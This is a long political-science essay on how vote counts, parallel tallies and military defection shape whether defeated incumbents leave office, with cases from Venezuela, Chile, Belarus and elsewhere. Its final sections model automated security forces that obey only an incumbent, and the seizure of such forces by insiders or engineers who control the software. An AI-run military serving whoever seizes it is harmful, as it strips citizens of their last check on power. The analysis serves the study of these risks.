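Callen and Long (2015), in *Institutional Corruption and Election Fraud*, tested whether officials cheat less when they expect someone to check whether vote totals change after leaving the polling station. They studied 471 polling centres in 19 provincial capitals during Afghanistan's parliamentary election of September 2010. On election day, their staff delivered letters to the managers of 238 randomly chosen centres, telling them that researchers would photograph the posted tally sheets the next day and look for changes in the later totals. Staff then visited all 471 centres.

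The two sets of figures differed at 78 percent of the polling substations where Callen and Long could compare them. A substation was typically a single classroom within a centre. One posted sheet recorded votes for several candidates, but the version in Kabul, which should have been a carbon copy, recorded no votes and named a different manager.

The letters seem to have reduced fraud. Candidates' representatives stole or damaged election materials at 8.1 percent of the centres that received a letter, compared with 18.9 percent of the others. The most powerful candidates got about 15 votes per substation at centres that received a letter, compared with 21 at the others. They also got fewer votes at centres within a kilometre of one that had received a letter, so there is no sign that fraud moved to nearby centres, as it seems to have done in Ghana.

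The direct evidence on changed votes is weaker, because Callen and Long's staff could photograph only about 20 percent of the sheets at centres with letters and 15 percent at the others. Many sheets had never gone up or had been taken down. The 78 percent figure may not be typical, and it could be too low if cheats removed the most revealing sheets. Callen and Long estimate that the letters prevented between 9 and 17 changed votes per substation for candidates connected to the provincial official in charge of adding up the results, but they can't rule out that the letters had no effect.

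The experiment also suggests that a parallel count can protect an election without informing the public. The managers changed their behaviour because of a letter that hardly any voters knew about. But they were local officials helping parliamentary candidates, and photographs may be much less of a deterrent to a president who expects to go to prison after losing.

### Withheld results and forged sheets

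Authorities who can't stop observers from copying posted counts can still withhold the official figures for each station. Zambia's electoral commission did not systematically publish these figures, so CCMG could compare individual stations in only four constituencies. CCMG asked the commission to publish images of the result forms from all 13,529 stations. Transparency International Zambia complained that officials had issued some of these forms late or not at all, and asked for station results in a machine-readable format.

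Other obstacles come earlier. Ruling-party supporters chased CCMG's observers away from two stations in Kalomo Central. The European Union's observer mission (EU EOM 2026) reported that the commission stopped counting and announcements nationwide for six hours on the day after the vote, citing attacks on polling staff and alleged theft of ballot boxes. In Tanzania, the authorities cut off the internet on election day in October 2025. Observers can still send text messages during an internet shutdown, but if the phone network also fails, they have to carry their reports by hand. The estimate may then arrive after the incumbent has been sworn in for another term.

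Publishing station results makes forgery riskier because local people can compare the official figure with the sheet they saw on the wall. If each forgery has only a one-in-ten chance of being noticed and reported, independently of the others, and officials forge 30 sheets, the probability that at least one is reported is 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96 percent. But more than one person or group has to keep a copy of the original. If a party has a photograph of one sheet and the commission publishes a different one, people elsewhere can't tell which is forged. Signatures and matching copies from rival parties help settle this. Sometimes the tampering is visible on the sheet, as in Malawi's 2019 presidential election, which judges annulled partly because officials had altered tally sheets with correction fluid.

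Nigeria has moved towards publishing results from each polling unit. allAfrica's *Nigeria* (2026) explains that before the 2023 general election, officials carried paper results from each unit through a chain of collation centres, and that manipulation often happened along the way. The electoral commission now has a public portal for these results, but after the Ekiti vote observers were still urging it to upload them promptly. Delay gives someone more time to replace a sheet. allAfrica warns that better tracking of results would not make elections credible by itself and would only move the biggest problem elsewhere.

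### From private conviction to common knowledge

A party's leaders may have counts copied down by observers at thousands of polling stations and be certain that they won, but if they announce only a total and don't publish the sheets, their opponents have no reason to believe it. The leaders are also sometimes wrong. Institute for Security Studies (2026) reports that Mundubile claimed victory the day after Zambia's vote on the basis of his party's own count. CCMG later put him about 14 points behind. Exit polls can also fail to convince opponents, since people who hear the same figure can disagree about whether the respondents lied.

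A nonpartisan group that announces its estimate on national radio can come much closer to creating common knowledge, because everyone hears the same figure at about the same time. But listeners can't check the sample, so they need to trust the organisers and know that others do too. This is one reason for churches to run parallel counts in a country where both camps attend them. Publishing every tally sheet reduces the need for trust, because residents can check the sheet from their own polling station and expect residents elsewhere to do the same. Timing also matters, because an incumbent can concede more easily before claiming victory. *Live from election day* (2026), by the Serbian observer group CRTA, promised a real-time projection of the results of the country's parliamentary election of 25 October 2026.

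In Zambia, the public received a mixed message, summarized in the headline of Fides' *Church-backed parallel vote count confirms Hichilema's victory, but irregularities and tensions remain* (2026). By confirming the winner, CCMG removed the reason to revolt for citizens who plan to do so only if a loser stays in office. The irregularities still gave a reason to those who had agreed to resist any serious violation of the rules, though some of them may have thought it pointless to risk a beating over votes that didn't change the winner. The courts should have been a safer place to challenge the irregularities, but the authorities closed them on 24 August, the last day for challenging the presidential result. A lawyer told Human Rights Watch (2026) that heavily armed police had ordered him to leave the High Court in Lusaka.

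## When the true result is known and the ruler stays

Soldiers and police may keep obeying the incumbent even when everyone knows that the incumbent has lost. An unarmed crowd can rarely beat an army, so the effect of a known defeat may depend on whether soldiers, police or officials defect, meaning that they refuse to carry out the incumbent's orders.

Magaloni's *The Game of Electoral Fraud and the Ousting of Authoritarian Rule* (2010) adds elections to Weingast's theory and links the vote to the outcome through defection. Magaloni argues that an opposition with no hope of winning a fight can still force an autocrat to hold clean elections and leave power, because mass disobedience may split the state and turn the armed forces against the autocrat.

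### Why an unarmed opposition can win

In Magaloni's model, the ruling party decides whether to steal the election, and then opposition parties B and C each decide whether to accept the result or call their supporters into the streets. In the first version, everyone knows the true result. The armed forces stay loyal if only one party protests. If both do, soldiers may refuse to attack the crowds because they can't kill everyone or aren't willing to.

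Let *d* be the probability that the armed forces defect when both parties protest, and add some invented payoffs. The ruling party gets 3 if it loses a clean election and leaves, and 9 if it steals the election and at least one opposition party accepts this. If both protest, it gets 8 if the army stays loyal and 0 if the army defects. It would rather leave than face both parties if

8(1 − *d*) < 3, that is, if *d* > 5/8.

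Suppose B won the election. B is ready to protest, but the ruling party offers C seats and ministries worth 2 for accepting the fraud. If C joins B instead, it gains 6 if the army defects and loses 3 if it doesn't. C joins if

6*d* − 3(1 − *d*) > 2, that is, if *d* > 5/9.

When *d* is below 56 percent, C takes the bribe and the ruling party stays in office. When *d* is above 62.5 percent, the ruling party leaves peacefully. Between those values, both opposition parties protest and the ruling party takes the risk of relying on the army.

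C's own voters can make it refuse the bribe. Magaloni calls voters radical if they would abandon a party that accepted fraud, even against a rival party. If C would lose 2 by angering them, the bribe brings it no net gain, and C joins whenever *d* is above 1/3. Stealing the election then becomes riskier, but the ruling party still leaves peacefully only if *d* is above 5/8. When *d* is between 1/3 and 5/8, radical voters bring about a confrontation.

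Fearon worries mainly about fraud that some citizens can't see, but in Magaloni's model the ruling party can get away with fraud that everyone sees, because some of its opponents do better by accepting it. Her main example is Mexico's 1988 presidential election, in which the ruling PRI committed massive fraud against the left-wing candidate Cuauhtémoc Cárdenas. The conservative PAN signed a joint petition against the fraud on election night but soon backed away. Soldiers were waiting in the basements of buildings in central Mexico City, and the PAN stood to gain from the official results, under which the PRI would now need the PAN's votes to change the constitution. Most PAN voters went along because they liked the left even less than they liked the PRI.

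In the second version of the model, voters don't know the true result, which can hurt an honest incumbent. If radical opposition voters outnumber moderate ones, an opposition party can gain support by alleging fraud after a clean election. An incumbent who expects to win then has a reason to hand the count to an independent commission, as the PRI did before the 1994 election. Magaloni thinks such commissions work only if the opposition could otherwise cause serious trouble.

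### What soldiers can learn from a count

Magaloni treats the army's behaviour as given and calls this an important limitation. Her model does not explain why *d* would be 30 percent in one country and 70 in another.

Soldiers have a coordination problem of their own. Suppose an officer gains 4 by having joined a mutiny that succeeds and loses 16, in prison or in front of a firing squad, by having joined one that fails. If *p* is the chance of success, the officer joins when

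4*p* > 16(1 − *p*), that is, when *p* > 4/5.

As with the hundred citizens, how much the officer dislikes the incumbent doesn't affect the calculation. A vote count can still raise *p*, because a heavy defeat suggests that the crowds will be too large to shoot and, where soldiers vote, that many in the barracks also voted against the incumbent. But an officer needs to know whether other officers will refuse an order, and those who voted for the opposition may still intend to obey. If the incumbent puts informers in every barracks, officers can't safely ask each other.

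A few commanders can decide almost by themselves whether the ruler stays. They don't have to guess what others will do, so they can weigh what they would lose under a new government, such as a business, a ministry or their freedom.

In *Mass Protests and the Military*, Croissant, Kuehn and Eschenauer compare how armies have responded to nonviolent mass protest against authoritarian governments. According to a summary by Saylor Academy, an online college, they argue that the type of regime and the military's record of human rights violations largely explain whether soldiers shoot protesters or defect. Neither factor depends on the latest vote. An army that has tortured people may fear trials if the opposition takes office, however large its margin of victory.

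### Chile, Ukraine and Belarus

These elections, along with Venezuela's in 2024, differ in how well people knew the result and in what the security forces did:

| | How people learned the result | Winner's lead | Security forces | Incumbent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chile 1988 | Parallel counts, then a junta member's admission | 12 points | Refused Pinochet emergency powers | Accepted defeat |
| Ukraine 2004 | Exit polls and observers | About 8 points in the repeat vote | Did not back the ruling party's candidate | Lost the repeat vote |
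| Belarus 2020 | Photographs from some polling stations | Unknown | Stayed loyal | Stayed |
| Venezuela 2024 | Tally sheets from 82 percent of polling stations | 37 points on those sheets | Stayed loyal | Stayed until the United States removed him |

In October 1988, Chileans voted on whether Augusto Pinochet, who had taken power in a coup in 1973, should rule for another eight years. Early official figures put him ahead, but counts by opposition and civic groups showed him losing. That night Fernando Matthei, the air force commander and a member of the junta, told reporters on his way into the presidential palace that he thought the "No" had won. Inside, Pinochet asked for emergency powers and the other commanders refused.

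Here the vote count seems to have swayed the military before any crowd had to act. But defeat was also fairly comfortable for the military. The junta's own constitution had scheduled the vote and left the armed forces a lot of power under an elected president, and Pinochet stayed on as army commander until 1998. In the example, if leaving had been worth 6 to the ruling party instead of 3, it would have left whenever *d* was above one-quarter.

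In Ukraine, officials declared Viktor Yanukovych, the ruling party's candidate, the narrow winner of the November 2004 runoff. Huge crowds protested, and broadcasters defied government censorship to report the rallies. The armed forces chose not to support Yanukovych, the Supreme Court annulled the result, and Viktor Yushchenko won the repeat with about 52 percent of the vote. A year earlier in Georgia, a parallel count had contradicted the official result of a parliamentary election. President Eduard Shevardnadze began to mobilise troops, but they refused to support him. Magaloni attributes both defections to the crowds. This may well be right, but people are also more willing to join a crowd when they have heard that the army is wavering.

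Belarus is a weaker test because nobody could establish the full count. Officials gave Alexander Lukashenko about 80 percent in August 2020 and his main opponent, Sviatlana Tsikhanouskaya, about 10. The online platform Golos collected photographs of the official records from more than a fifth of polling stations. The records from those stations alone gave Tsikhanouskaya about four-fifths of the votes that officials reported for her nationwide, so the official result was almost certainly false. But the photographs probably came disproportionately from stations where staff had counted honestly, so they couldn't prove that she had won, or by how much. The police detained thousands of protesters in the first few days, and the security forces stayed united.

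### Venezuela's proof

Venezuela's opposition came much closer to a complete proof. Each voting machine there prints a paper receipt for every voter. After the polls close, it prints a tally sheet for the party agents before transmitting the result. Poll workers also hand-count the receipts from about half the machines, which they choose by lot on the spot. Kronick (2024), in *On the validity of vote counts published by the Venezuelan opposition*, explains that if someone had rigged the machines, either voters would have seen the wrong name on their receipts or the hand counts wouldn't have matched the tally sheets.

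Shortly after midnight on 29 July 2024, Venezuela's electoral council announced that Nicolás Maduro had beaten the opposition candidate, Edmundo González, by 51.2 percent to 44.2. It called his lead irreversible, although by its own later figures he was about 700,000 votes ahead with about 2.3 million still to count. It published no results by polling station, blaming a cyberattack, and cancelled the three audits due after the vote. The opposition put its tally sheets online. According to the Carter Center's *Observation of the 2024 Presidential Election in Venezuela* (2025), these covered 24,533 of 30,026 polling stations and gave González 7.16 million votes to Maduro's 3.24 million.

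The missing stations couldn't have changed the winner, because they had 3.58 million registered voters and González led by 3.92 million. Even if all of them had voted for Maduro, González would have won 50.2 percent to 47.8 percent. The Carter Center checked 100 randomly chosen stations and found that the published figures matched the photographed sheets at all of them. PBS's *AP review* (2024) reports that the Associated Press did its own count by decoding the machine-readable codes on almost 24,000 sheets.

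The government said the sheets were forgeries, and the Supreme Court endorsed the official result in August. Kronick noted that month that Brazil, Colombia and Mexico had not taken a position. A loyal supporter of Maduro might therefore still have believed that he had won. The army is less likely to have believed this, since it had more than 230,000 people guarding polling centres and machines on election day. Soldiers could also vote, and many probably voted for González. "Soldiers saw with their own eyes the country's triumph over tyranny," the opposition leader María Corina Machado told a rally two days after the election, according to Michigan Public's *Venezuela's Maduro threatens reprisals as disputed election protests become deadly* (2024).

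The defence minister, Vladimir Padrino López, responded by pledging "absolute loyalty" to Maduro in front of rows of officers. He repeated the pledge a week later, after the opposition appealed to the armed forces again, according to DW's *Venezuela election* (2024). The unrest left 24 people dead and led to about 2,200 arrests, according to the University of Navarra's *Maduro and the support of the Armed Forces* (2024). González fled to Spain in September and Machado went into hiding.

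Maduro had given commanders plenty to lose. TribLive mentions cabinet seats and control of ports, oil concessions and mining projects. *Voting under Autocracy* also describes surveillance and measures to prevent coups. In the officer's calculation, the spoils affect commanders who can decide for themselves, and the surveillance keeps *p* low for everyone below them.

Maduro kept a voting system that could prove his defeat. According to Corrales and Kronick's *How Maduro Stole Venezuela's Vote* (2025), his predecessor, Hugo Chávez, installed it when he was popular and wanted to defend real victories against false accusations of fraud, much as the PRI did with its commission. Maduro could keep it because the army's loyalty meant he could stay in office even if he lost, while the machines would make any victory more convincing.

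Some invented numbers illustrate this insurance. Suppose an incumbent can always claim victory under a system that nobody trusts, and that this disputed victory is worth 8. Under a transparent system, a proven victory is worth 10, and a proven defeat is worth 5 if the army keeps the incumbent in office and 0 if it doesn't. An incumbent who is sure of the army will prefer the transparent system if the chance of winning is above 60 percent. If the army would defect half the time after a defeat, that chance must exceed 73 percent. A loyal army therefore makes an incumbent more willing to risk an honest count. This reasoning fits Maduro's earlier elections better than the one in 2024, when polls showed him far behind, though the same polls had overestimated the opposition in recent elections.

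Tarre (2024), in *Is This the Beginning of Maduro's End?*, judged just after the vote that Maduro was weaker than he appeared, even if the generals backed him. He lasted another seventeen months, and it was the United States, not Venezuelans, that brought him down (La República, *El líder venezolano se compromete a celebrar elecciones mientras Machado ejerce presión*, 2026). According to El Punto Crítico's *Respalda Machado declarar vacante presidencia en Venezuela* (2026), he fell on 3 January 2026 and is in a New York prison awaiting trial on charges that include "narcoterrorism". His fall doesn't count as a success for a theory of self-enforcing democracy, because the enforcer came from outside.

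The count didn't settle who would succeed him either. Delcy Rodríguez, Maduro's vice president, governs as interim president under pressure from Washington. MercoPress' *Machado unveils her government programme for Venezuela* (2026) reports that Machado, who returned to Caracas in October, expects an election in 2027, but the authorities still bar her from running and haven't set a date. The American plan is to replace the Supreme Court's judges and the electoral council, then declare the presidency vacant and call a vote. Infobae's *Machado y Rodríguez se lanzan en campaña para unas elecciones* (2026) adds that Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, also wants Venezuela to make progress on restructuring its debt and reforming its security forces before the vote. More than 300 political prisoners remain in custody. Rodríguez and Machado are both courting the US government as well as the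 voters.

Machado has promised "justice without revenge" and told public employees that they have nothing to fear. Soldiers who believe these promises could be more willing to accept the next result. But she also wants to rebuild the armed forces so that they never again serve a political project, and some officers may see that as a threat to their careers.

### How often mass protest succeeds

Larger samples suggest that Venezuela's failed protests were not unusual for their time. The political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan studied 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006, most of which aimed to remove a government or end an occupation. The nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53 percent of the time and the violent ones 26 percent. Chenoweth and Stephan attribute much of the difference to size, because far more people can join a march or a strike than a guerrilla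 army. They add that large, varied crowds are more likely to include soldiers' friends and relatives.

Nonviolent campaigns have since become less successful. Chenoweth later estimated that about 65 percent succeeded in the 1990s and fewer than 34 percent in the 2010s. This may be partly because they became smaller. At its peak, the average campaign involved 2.7 percent of the population in the 1990s and 1.3 percent in the 2010s. Chenoweth also thinks that movements came to rely too much on marches, which do less economic damage than strikes, and that governments learned from each other how to divide protesters and keep their own officials loyal.

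Phones and social media may also have made it easier to start a campaign. Weak movements that would once have gone unnoticed may now be large enough to be counted, which would lower the success rate even if strong movements did as well as before.

Most of these campaigns didn't follow a stolen election, so they are only indirect evidence about vote counts. The evidence on elections concerns the earlier step of getting people to protest. Protests are more common after observers criticise an election, and Hyde and Marinov find that they also last longer. In Venezuela people protested within a day, but the army stopped them.

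### Defeats that leave no protest to count

Venezuela shows that an incumbent can stay in power after a widely known defeat. It doesn't show how often this happens, because incumbents who expect the army to defect may leave before anyone protests, like the losers who step down quietly in Little and colleagues' model.

Suppose 100 incumbents lose elections and everyone knows it. Eighty leave at once because they expect the army to desert them. The other 20 refuse to go because they expect the army to stay loyal, and 15 of them are right. Someone who studies only those 20 confrontations will find that the incumbent stayed in office three times out of four, even though 85 of the 100 left.

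Crediting all 80 quiet exits to the threat of defection would be just as wrong. If half of those incumbents would have left even with a loyal army, because they expected a decent life in opposition or another chance to win, the threat removed only 45 of the 100.

Magaloni cites two peaceful exits as evidence that a credible threat of revolt can make a ruling party leave office. Senegal's Socialist Party left in 2000 after 40 years, and Kenya's ruling party, KANU, left in 2002 after almost as long. In both countries, a divided opposition had united before the election, and she infers that this made its threat credible enough. But a united opposition also gets more votes for its candidate. KANU's Daniel arap Moi had won in 1992 and 1997 with 36 and 40 percent because his opponents split the rest. Unity may therefore have mattered in 2002 because it produced a clear defeat, which KANU may have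 accepted for reasons unrelated to the army. The Kenyan case would be stronger evidence if KANU had previously lost to a divided opposition and stayed in power.

The best-documented defeats may also overrepresent countries where the army was unlikely to defect. If Corrales and Kronick are right, incumbents are more willing to tolerate a transparent count when they trust the army to protect them from the result. Incumbents who doubt their soldiers have more reason to hide the numbers or cancel the vote. Soldiers in other countries might therefore respond more to the same evidence than soldiers in the documented cases did.

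## How the models change when numbers no longer decide a revolt

In the models so far, an incumbent is in danger if enough people resist. Automated force could change this, because it leaves few people who could refuse an order. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) warns that people could then lose revolt as their last resort against a government that ignores them.

Four of the models need only a small change to cover an incumbent with this kind of force. The changes below are new and do not appear in the original works. They all start by assuming that the machines always obey the incumbent. Whether any government will have such machines is a separate question.

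### Machines that fight for one side

In Londregan and Vindigni's model, the opposition L defeats the incumbent's side R with probability *nL*/(*nL* + *nR*), where *nL* and *nR* are the numbers who would fight. Now give R machines that fight as well as *M* people. L's chance becomes

*nL* / (*nL* + *nR* + *M*).

This assumes that voters on both sides are equally likely to fight, and that the machines are just as effective if R has no human supporters at all. With 100 voters, L's chances are:

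| Machine force *M* | L wins the vote 60–40 | L wins every vote |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 100% |
| 20 | 50% | 83% |
| 100 | 30% | 50% |
| 900 | 6% | 10% |

Machines give a party military strength even if it has no voters, whereas better rifles only make each of its voters count for more. With *M* at 100, an incumbent whom everybody voted against has an even chance of winning the war.

The vote still counts people as accurately as before, but it matters less to the outcome. If ten voters switch from R to L, L's chance rises by 10 percentage points when there are no machines, by 5 when *M* is 100, and by 1 when *M* is 900.

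Suppose again that the sides are dividing something worth 100 and that each loses 10 by fighting. If L wins the election 60–40, it could expect 50 from a war without machines, so R has to offer at least that much. When *M* is 100, L could expect only 20 from a war. When *M* is 900, L would do better to accept nothing than to fight, and even a unanimous vote for L would only make it indifferent between the two. Peace is then quite safe, but no election result gives the incumbent a reason to leave.

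Peace is less safe if L doesn't know about the machines. Suppose *M* is 100 but L thinks it is zero. L puts its chance of winning at 60 percent and demands at least 50, while R puts its own chance at 70 percent and demands at least 60. Such overconfidence could also cause a war before an election, but the vote count could correct it. The count can't correct L's mistake about the machines, because both sides already accept the count and nobody publishes the number of machines.

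### A revolt that can fail

In Fearon's first model, a revolt by all the citizens always succeeds. Suppose instead that it succeeds with probability *s*, and that if it fails, citizens never trust each other to revolt again. An incumbent who steals the whole year's resources, *v*, then has a 1 − *s* chance of keeping everything in all later years. An incumbent who gives the citizens a total of *X* each year prefers to stay honest if

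(*v* − *X*)/(1 − *δ*) ≥ *v* + (1 − *s*)*δv*/(1 − *δ*),

which simplifies to

*X* ≤ *sδv*.

A citizen who revolts pays *c* now and has only an *s* chance of getting a share *x* in future. The most that a citizen will pay is therefore *sδx*/(1 − *δ*). If *n* citizens divide the largest possible *X* equally, this comes to

*c* ≤ *s*²*δ*²*v* / (*n*(1 − *δ*)).

The chance of success, *s*, appears twice because a revolt that might fail extracts less from the incumbent and is also less likely to save what it extracts. In the earlier example, *v* was 1,000, *n* was 100 and *δ* was 0.9. If revolt always succeeds, each citizen gets 9 a year and will bear a cost of up to 81. If *s* is 0.5, each citizen gets 4.5 and will bear a cost of up to about 20. If *s* is 0.1, the share is 0.9 and the limit is about 0.8, so a lost day's wages might be enough to keep people at home.

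The effect on peaceful exits is more drastic. In the original model, a defeated incumbent has no reason to stay, because the revolt is bound to succeed. But if there is any chance that it will fail, staying is worth

(1 − *s*)*δv*/(1 − *δ*).

This is 4,500 if *s* is 0.5, and it is still 90 if *s* is 0.99. The incumbent now needs a reason to leave that is worth at least this much, such as a pension, immunity from prosecution or a decent chance of returning to office. Without one, defeated incumbents always stay and make the citizens revolt. Elections would then no longer spare citizens from having to remove incumbents by force, which was their main benefit in Fearon's third model.

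These results are sensitive to the assumption that citizens give up after one failure. If they instead revolt every year until the thief falls, with the same chance of success each time, the limit on *X* becomes *sδv*/(1 − *δ* + *sδ*). With *s* at 0.5, each citizen can get about 8.2 a year and will bear a cost of about 37. Even with *s* at 0.1, each can get about 4.7 a year, more than five times the amount when citizens give up after one failure. An incumbent who can't be certain of crushing every revolt may therefore care more about preventing a second revolt than about winning the first, and cameras that identify everyone who took part would help prevent it.

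### Protest that does less harm

An incumbent can also use machines to make protest easier to live with. In Little and colleagues' model, an incumbent who stands firm gets 1 − *ρ*, where *ρ* is the share of potential protesters who turn out. Suppose automated police keep the roads open and the ministries safe, so that only a fraction *λ* (lambda) of the harm remains. The payoff becomes 1 − *λρ*. If yielding is worth 0.6, the incumbent leaves when

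*ρ* > 0.4/*λ*.

This means a turnout of more than 40 percent when *λ* is 1 and more than 80 percent when *λ* is 0.5. If *λ* is below 0.4, the incumbent stays even if every potential protester turns out.

The vote can keep its full power even when the harm is halved. In the earlier example with a perfectly accurate count, an incumbent with just under 50 percent of the vote faces either about 97 percent of potential protesters or about 3 percent, depending on what people expect of each other. A turnout of 97 percent is enough to remove the incumbent whether *λ* is 1 or 0.5. The 50 percent rule holds until *λ* falls to about 0.41, and then fails. Until that point, people who watched only how losers behaved on election night would see no change. Little and colleagues find the same pattern when protest becomes more costly.

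The decline is smoother when only one level of protest is possible after each result. In the earlier example of a polarised country, with *b* at 2, an incumbent had to leave with less than 63 percent of the vote. That threshold falls to about 60 percent when *λ* is 0.5 and about 55 percent when it is 0.42.

All these figures come from the January 2013 version of the model, in which citizens don't care whether the protest succeeds and would keep turning out in huge numbers against an incumbent who ignored them. In the December version they do care, and in its earlier example a protest needed half of potential protesters to succeed. If machines reduce all the harm from protest to a fraction *λ* of what it was, the share needed rises to 0.5/*λ*, and citizens can enforce the 50 percent rule only while *λ* is above about 0.54. Below that, moderates expect a protest after a narrow defeat to fail,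 so they stay at home.

The results differ somewhat under the formula in *Public Communication in Regime Change games* (2025), where a regime that defends itself gets its own strength minus the size of the attack. Machines then make the incumbent stronger without reducing the harm each protester does. Adding 0.4 to the payoff from standing firm raises the necessary turnout from 40 to 80 percent, and if more than 0.6 is added, even full turnout can't remove the incumbent. This formula may describe a general strike better, because police drones can't do the strikers' work, such as unloading ships.

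### Taking turns when one side is sure to win a fight

These changes can also affect the theory that losers wait for the next election. That theory doesn't depend on mass revolt, but it does depend on the loser having something to fear from a fight. In Fearon's version, a party that would win a fight with probability *q* accepts elections only if it wins at least (1 − *α*)*q* of them, where *α* is the share of the country's wealth that fighting would destroy.

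Suppose automated force belongs to one party and raises *q* almost to 1. That party will then accept elections only if it wins at least 1 − *α* of them. If fighting destroys 30 percent of the country's wealth, the threshold is 70 percent, up from 63 percent when *q* was 0.9. The weaker party will accept elections however rarely it wins them, because it would lose any fight.

Fighting may also destroy less. A party that can arrest its rivals overnight and leave the factories running might destroy only 5 percent of the country's wealth, and it would then insist on winning 95 percent of elections. This drop in destruction is less certain than the rise in *q*, because automated weapons could also make fighting more destructive, especially if both sides had them.

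A party that has just lost is harder to satisfy. If it can seize office at once and gives the next term a weight of 0.9, it accepts defeat only if it expects to win at least a share (1 − *α*)/0.9 of future elections, where *α* is the share of wealth that fighting destroys. The required share is 78 percent when fighting destroys 30 percent of wealth and 100 percent when it destroys 10 percent. When fighting destroys less than 10 percent, the party won't accept defeat even if it expects to win every future election.

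These figures fit Przeworski, Rivero and Xi's result that a ruler and an opposition can credibly take turns in power through elections if their forces are balanced enough. *Self-Enforcing Power Dynamics* (Luo 2023) takes this result as a starting point.

### Losing the power to resist slowly or all at once

An opposition that sees its chances falling may fight while it still can. Suppose the government has 100 to spend every year. With *δ* at 0.9, this year and all later years are worth 1,000 today. A war would decide who controls the money for good, and would cost each side 100. L has just won the vote 60–40 and the incumbent has no machines yet, so L would have a 60% chance of winning a war and could expect 600 − 100 = 500 from it.

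If *M* will reach 100 by next year, L's chance of winning will fall to 30 percent, and it could then expect only 200 from a war. The incumbent can offer L the whole of this year's 100. It can also promise generous payments later, but L has no reason to believe that it will pay more than 200 once the machines are ready. Waiting is therefore worth at most

100 + 0.9 × 200 = 280,

and L fights now.

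*The Inefficient Use of Power* (Powell 2004) shows more generally that costly conflict is unavoidable, even if both sides know everything, when power shifts within a single period by more than the bargaining surplus. In the example, the surplus is the 200 that a war would waste. R could expect 300 from a war this year and 600 from a war next year. That 600 is worth 540 today, so power shifts by 240, which is more than the surplus.

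If the incumbent builds the machines more slowly, so that L's chance of winning a war falls only from 60 to about 54 percent in the first year, L does as well by taking the 100 and waiting as by fighting. The same is true the next year. After six years of such payments, L's chance is down to about 16 percent, and a war would bring L only about 59. The incumbent can pay L that amount once and then build as many machines as it likes.

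L never does better by fighting during those years, and it loses no money, because the payments, valued at the start, are worth as much as the war would have been. But the citizens who receive the payments are not the ones who later live under an incumbent they cannot vote out. The incumbent has some control over how fast this happens. *Monopolizing Violence and Consolidating Power* (Powell 2013) studies that choice for governments that face an armed opposition.

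Luo is more hopeful about gradual change. In his model, a ruler can grow stronger whenever the opposition is unable to fight, but only up to a physical limit that depends partly on military technology. If the limit is intermediate, the opposition can hold the ruler well below it by threatening to fight if the ruler goes past an agreed point. Raising the limit can make the ruler easier to restrain, because an opposition with more to fear is more likely to carry out its threat. But if the limit is extremely high, no agreement to share power holds.

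In Luo's model, the opposition is a single player who can see exactly how strong the ruler is. Citizens, however, would first have to agree on how many machines are too many, and then find out when the incumbent had passed that number. They couldn't learn this from an election, and might even be misled by one, because under the 50 percent rule defeated incumbents would still be leaving office shortly before the rule failed.

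### From how many resist to who can remove

In the cases so far, the machines always obey the incumbent. But a small group might be able to disable them, perhaps a few commanders or the engineers who control the software updates. The threshold *k* is then tiny, but only members of that group count towards it, no matter how many other people protest.

The models need little change when numbers no longer decide a revolt. Fearon allows his citizens to be organised groups, and Little and colleagues note that theirs could be elites able to oust the regime. A vote count can still coordinate whichever *k* people are able to remove the incumbent, however few they are. In the earlier example of a mutiny, an officer joined if the chance of success was above four in five. If all the officers who matter expect each other to act against an incumbent who stays after losing, a published defeat can raise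 each officer's estimate of that chance above four in five, even though no crowd could have removed the incumbent.

When a few people can decide a revolt, the vote count helps them coordinate most if they can't safely talk to each other. Five engineers who share an office and trust each other can plan without an election. A single person with a master key doesn't need to coordinate with anyone, so the count matters only if that person cares about it.

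The power to remove the incumbent also doesn't give anyone a reason to protect the voters. In Fearon's first model, a group of five with this power could keep all the benefits, 180 a year each, and each member would accept a loss of up to 1,620 to defend them, twenty times what each of the hundred citizens would accept. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) says an automated military might be seized by foreign enemies, people at the companies that build it, or those already in power. It is hard to see why any of them would give up their share because an incumbent had lost an election.

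Some evidence suggests that potential coup plotters pay attention to votes. Rozenas and Zeigler (2019), in *From Ballot-Boxes to Barracks*, found that incumbents who had done well in elections faced fewer coup attempts, but only under electoral systems that give people little reason to vote tactically, where votes are a better guide to real support. Wig and Rød (2016), in *Cues to Coup Plotters*, studied dictatorships and found support for the idea that poor election results trigger coups. They argue that members of the regime act to prevent a revolution that would cost them their privileges, either by making concessions to the opposition or by increasing repression.

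Both explanations depend on the public being dangerous. Rozenas and Zeigler's plotters want to know whether removing the incumbent would provoke unrest, and Wig and Rød's elites are afraid of revolution. If machines could put down any unrest, neither group would have the same reason to study the results. The mechanism in Casper and Tyson's *Popular Protest and Elite Coordination in a Coup d'etat* is more likely to keep working. In their model, protests give elites a public signal that helps them coordinate a coup, and elites overreact to it because each knows the others have seen it too. A vote count could have this effect even if the voters were harmless. But then it would matter almost entirely because of what elites expected of each other, and they could come to ignore it just as easily.

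### What estimates from past coups can add

No country has yet had a security force that could operate without people, so nobody can test these extensions directly. The closest estimates concern coups. Baker, Eltokhy and Guo (2026), in *Empirical Global Games of Regime Change*, fit a global game to data on about 130 countries between 1950 and 2021. They separate how much people would gain by overthrowing a regime from how strong the regime is. This distinction is useful here because an election provides information about the gain, while automated force changes the regime's strength.

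In their model, strength is the share of potential participants that a coup needs in order to succeed. If it is 0.3, three in ten are enough. If it is above 1, the coup fails even if everyone joins. Let participants gain *b* if the coup succeeds and lose 1 if it fails. When each of them has a nearly exact idea of the regime's strength, the regime falls if that strength is no greater than

*b*/(1 + *b*).

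People can overthrow a regime with a strength of up to 0.5 if *b* is 1, and up to 0.9 if *b* is 9. The limit stays below 1 however much they would gain. A landslide against the incumbent might indicate a very large *b*, but people still could not overthrow a regime whose machines had raised its strength above 1.

Baker and colleagues then use the fitted model to simulate what would have happened if regimes had been weaker. The simulation covers a subset of their data with 5,076 country-years, of which 398 had a coup attempt and 173 had a successful one. With weaker regimes, attempts stay at 398 and successes rise to about 200. To weaken the regimes, they increase a measure of coup-proofing, meaning arrangements designed to prevent coups. In their data, more coup-proofing goes with weaker regimes, perhaps because governments adopt it when they are in danger.

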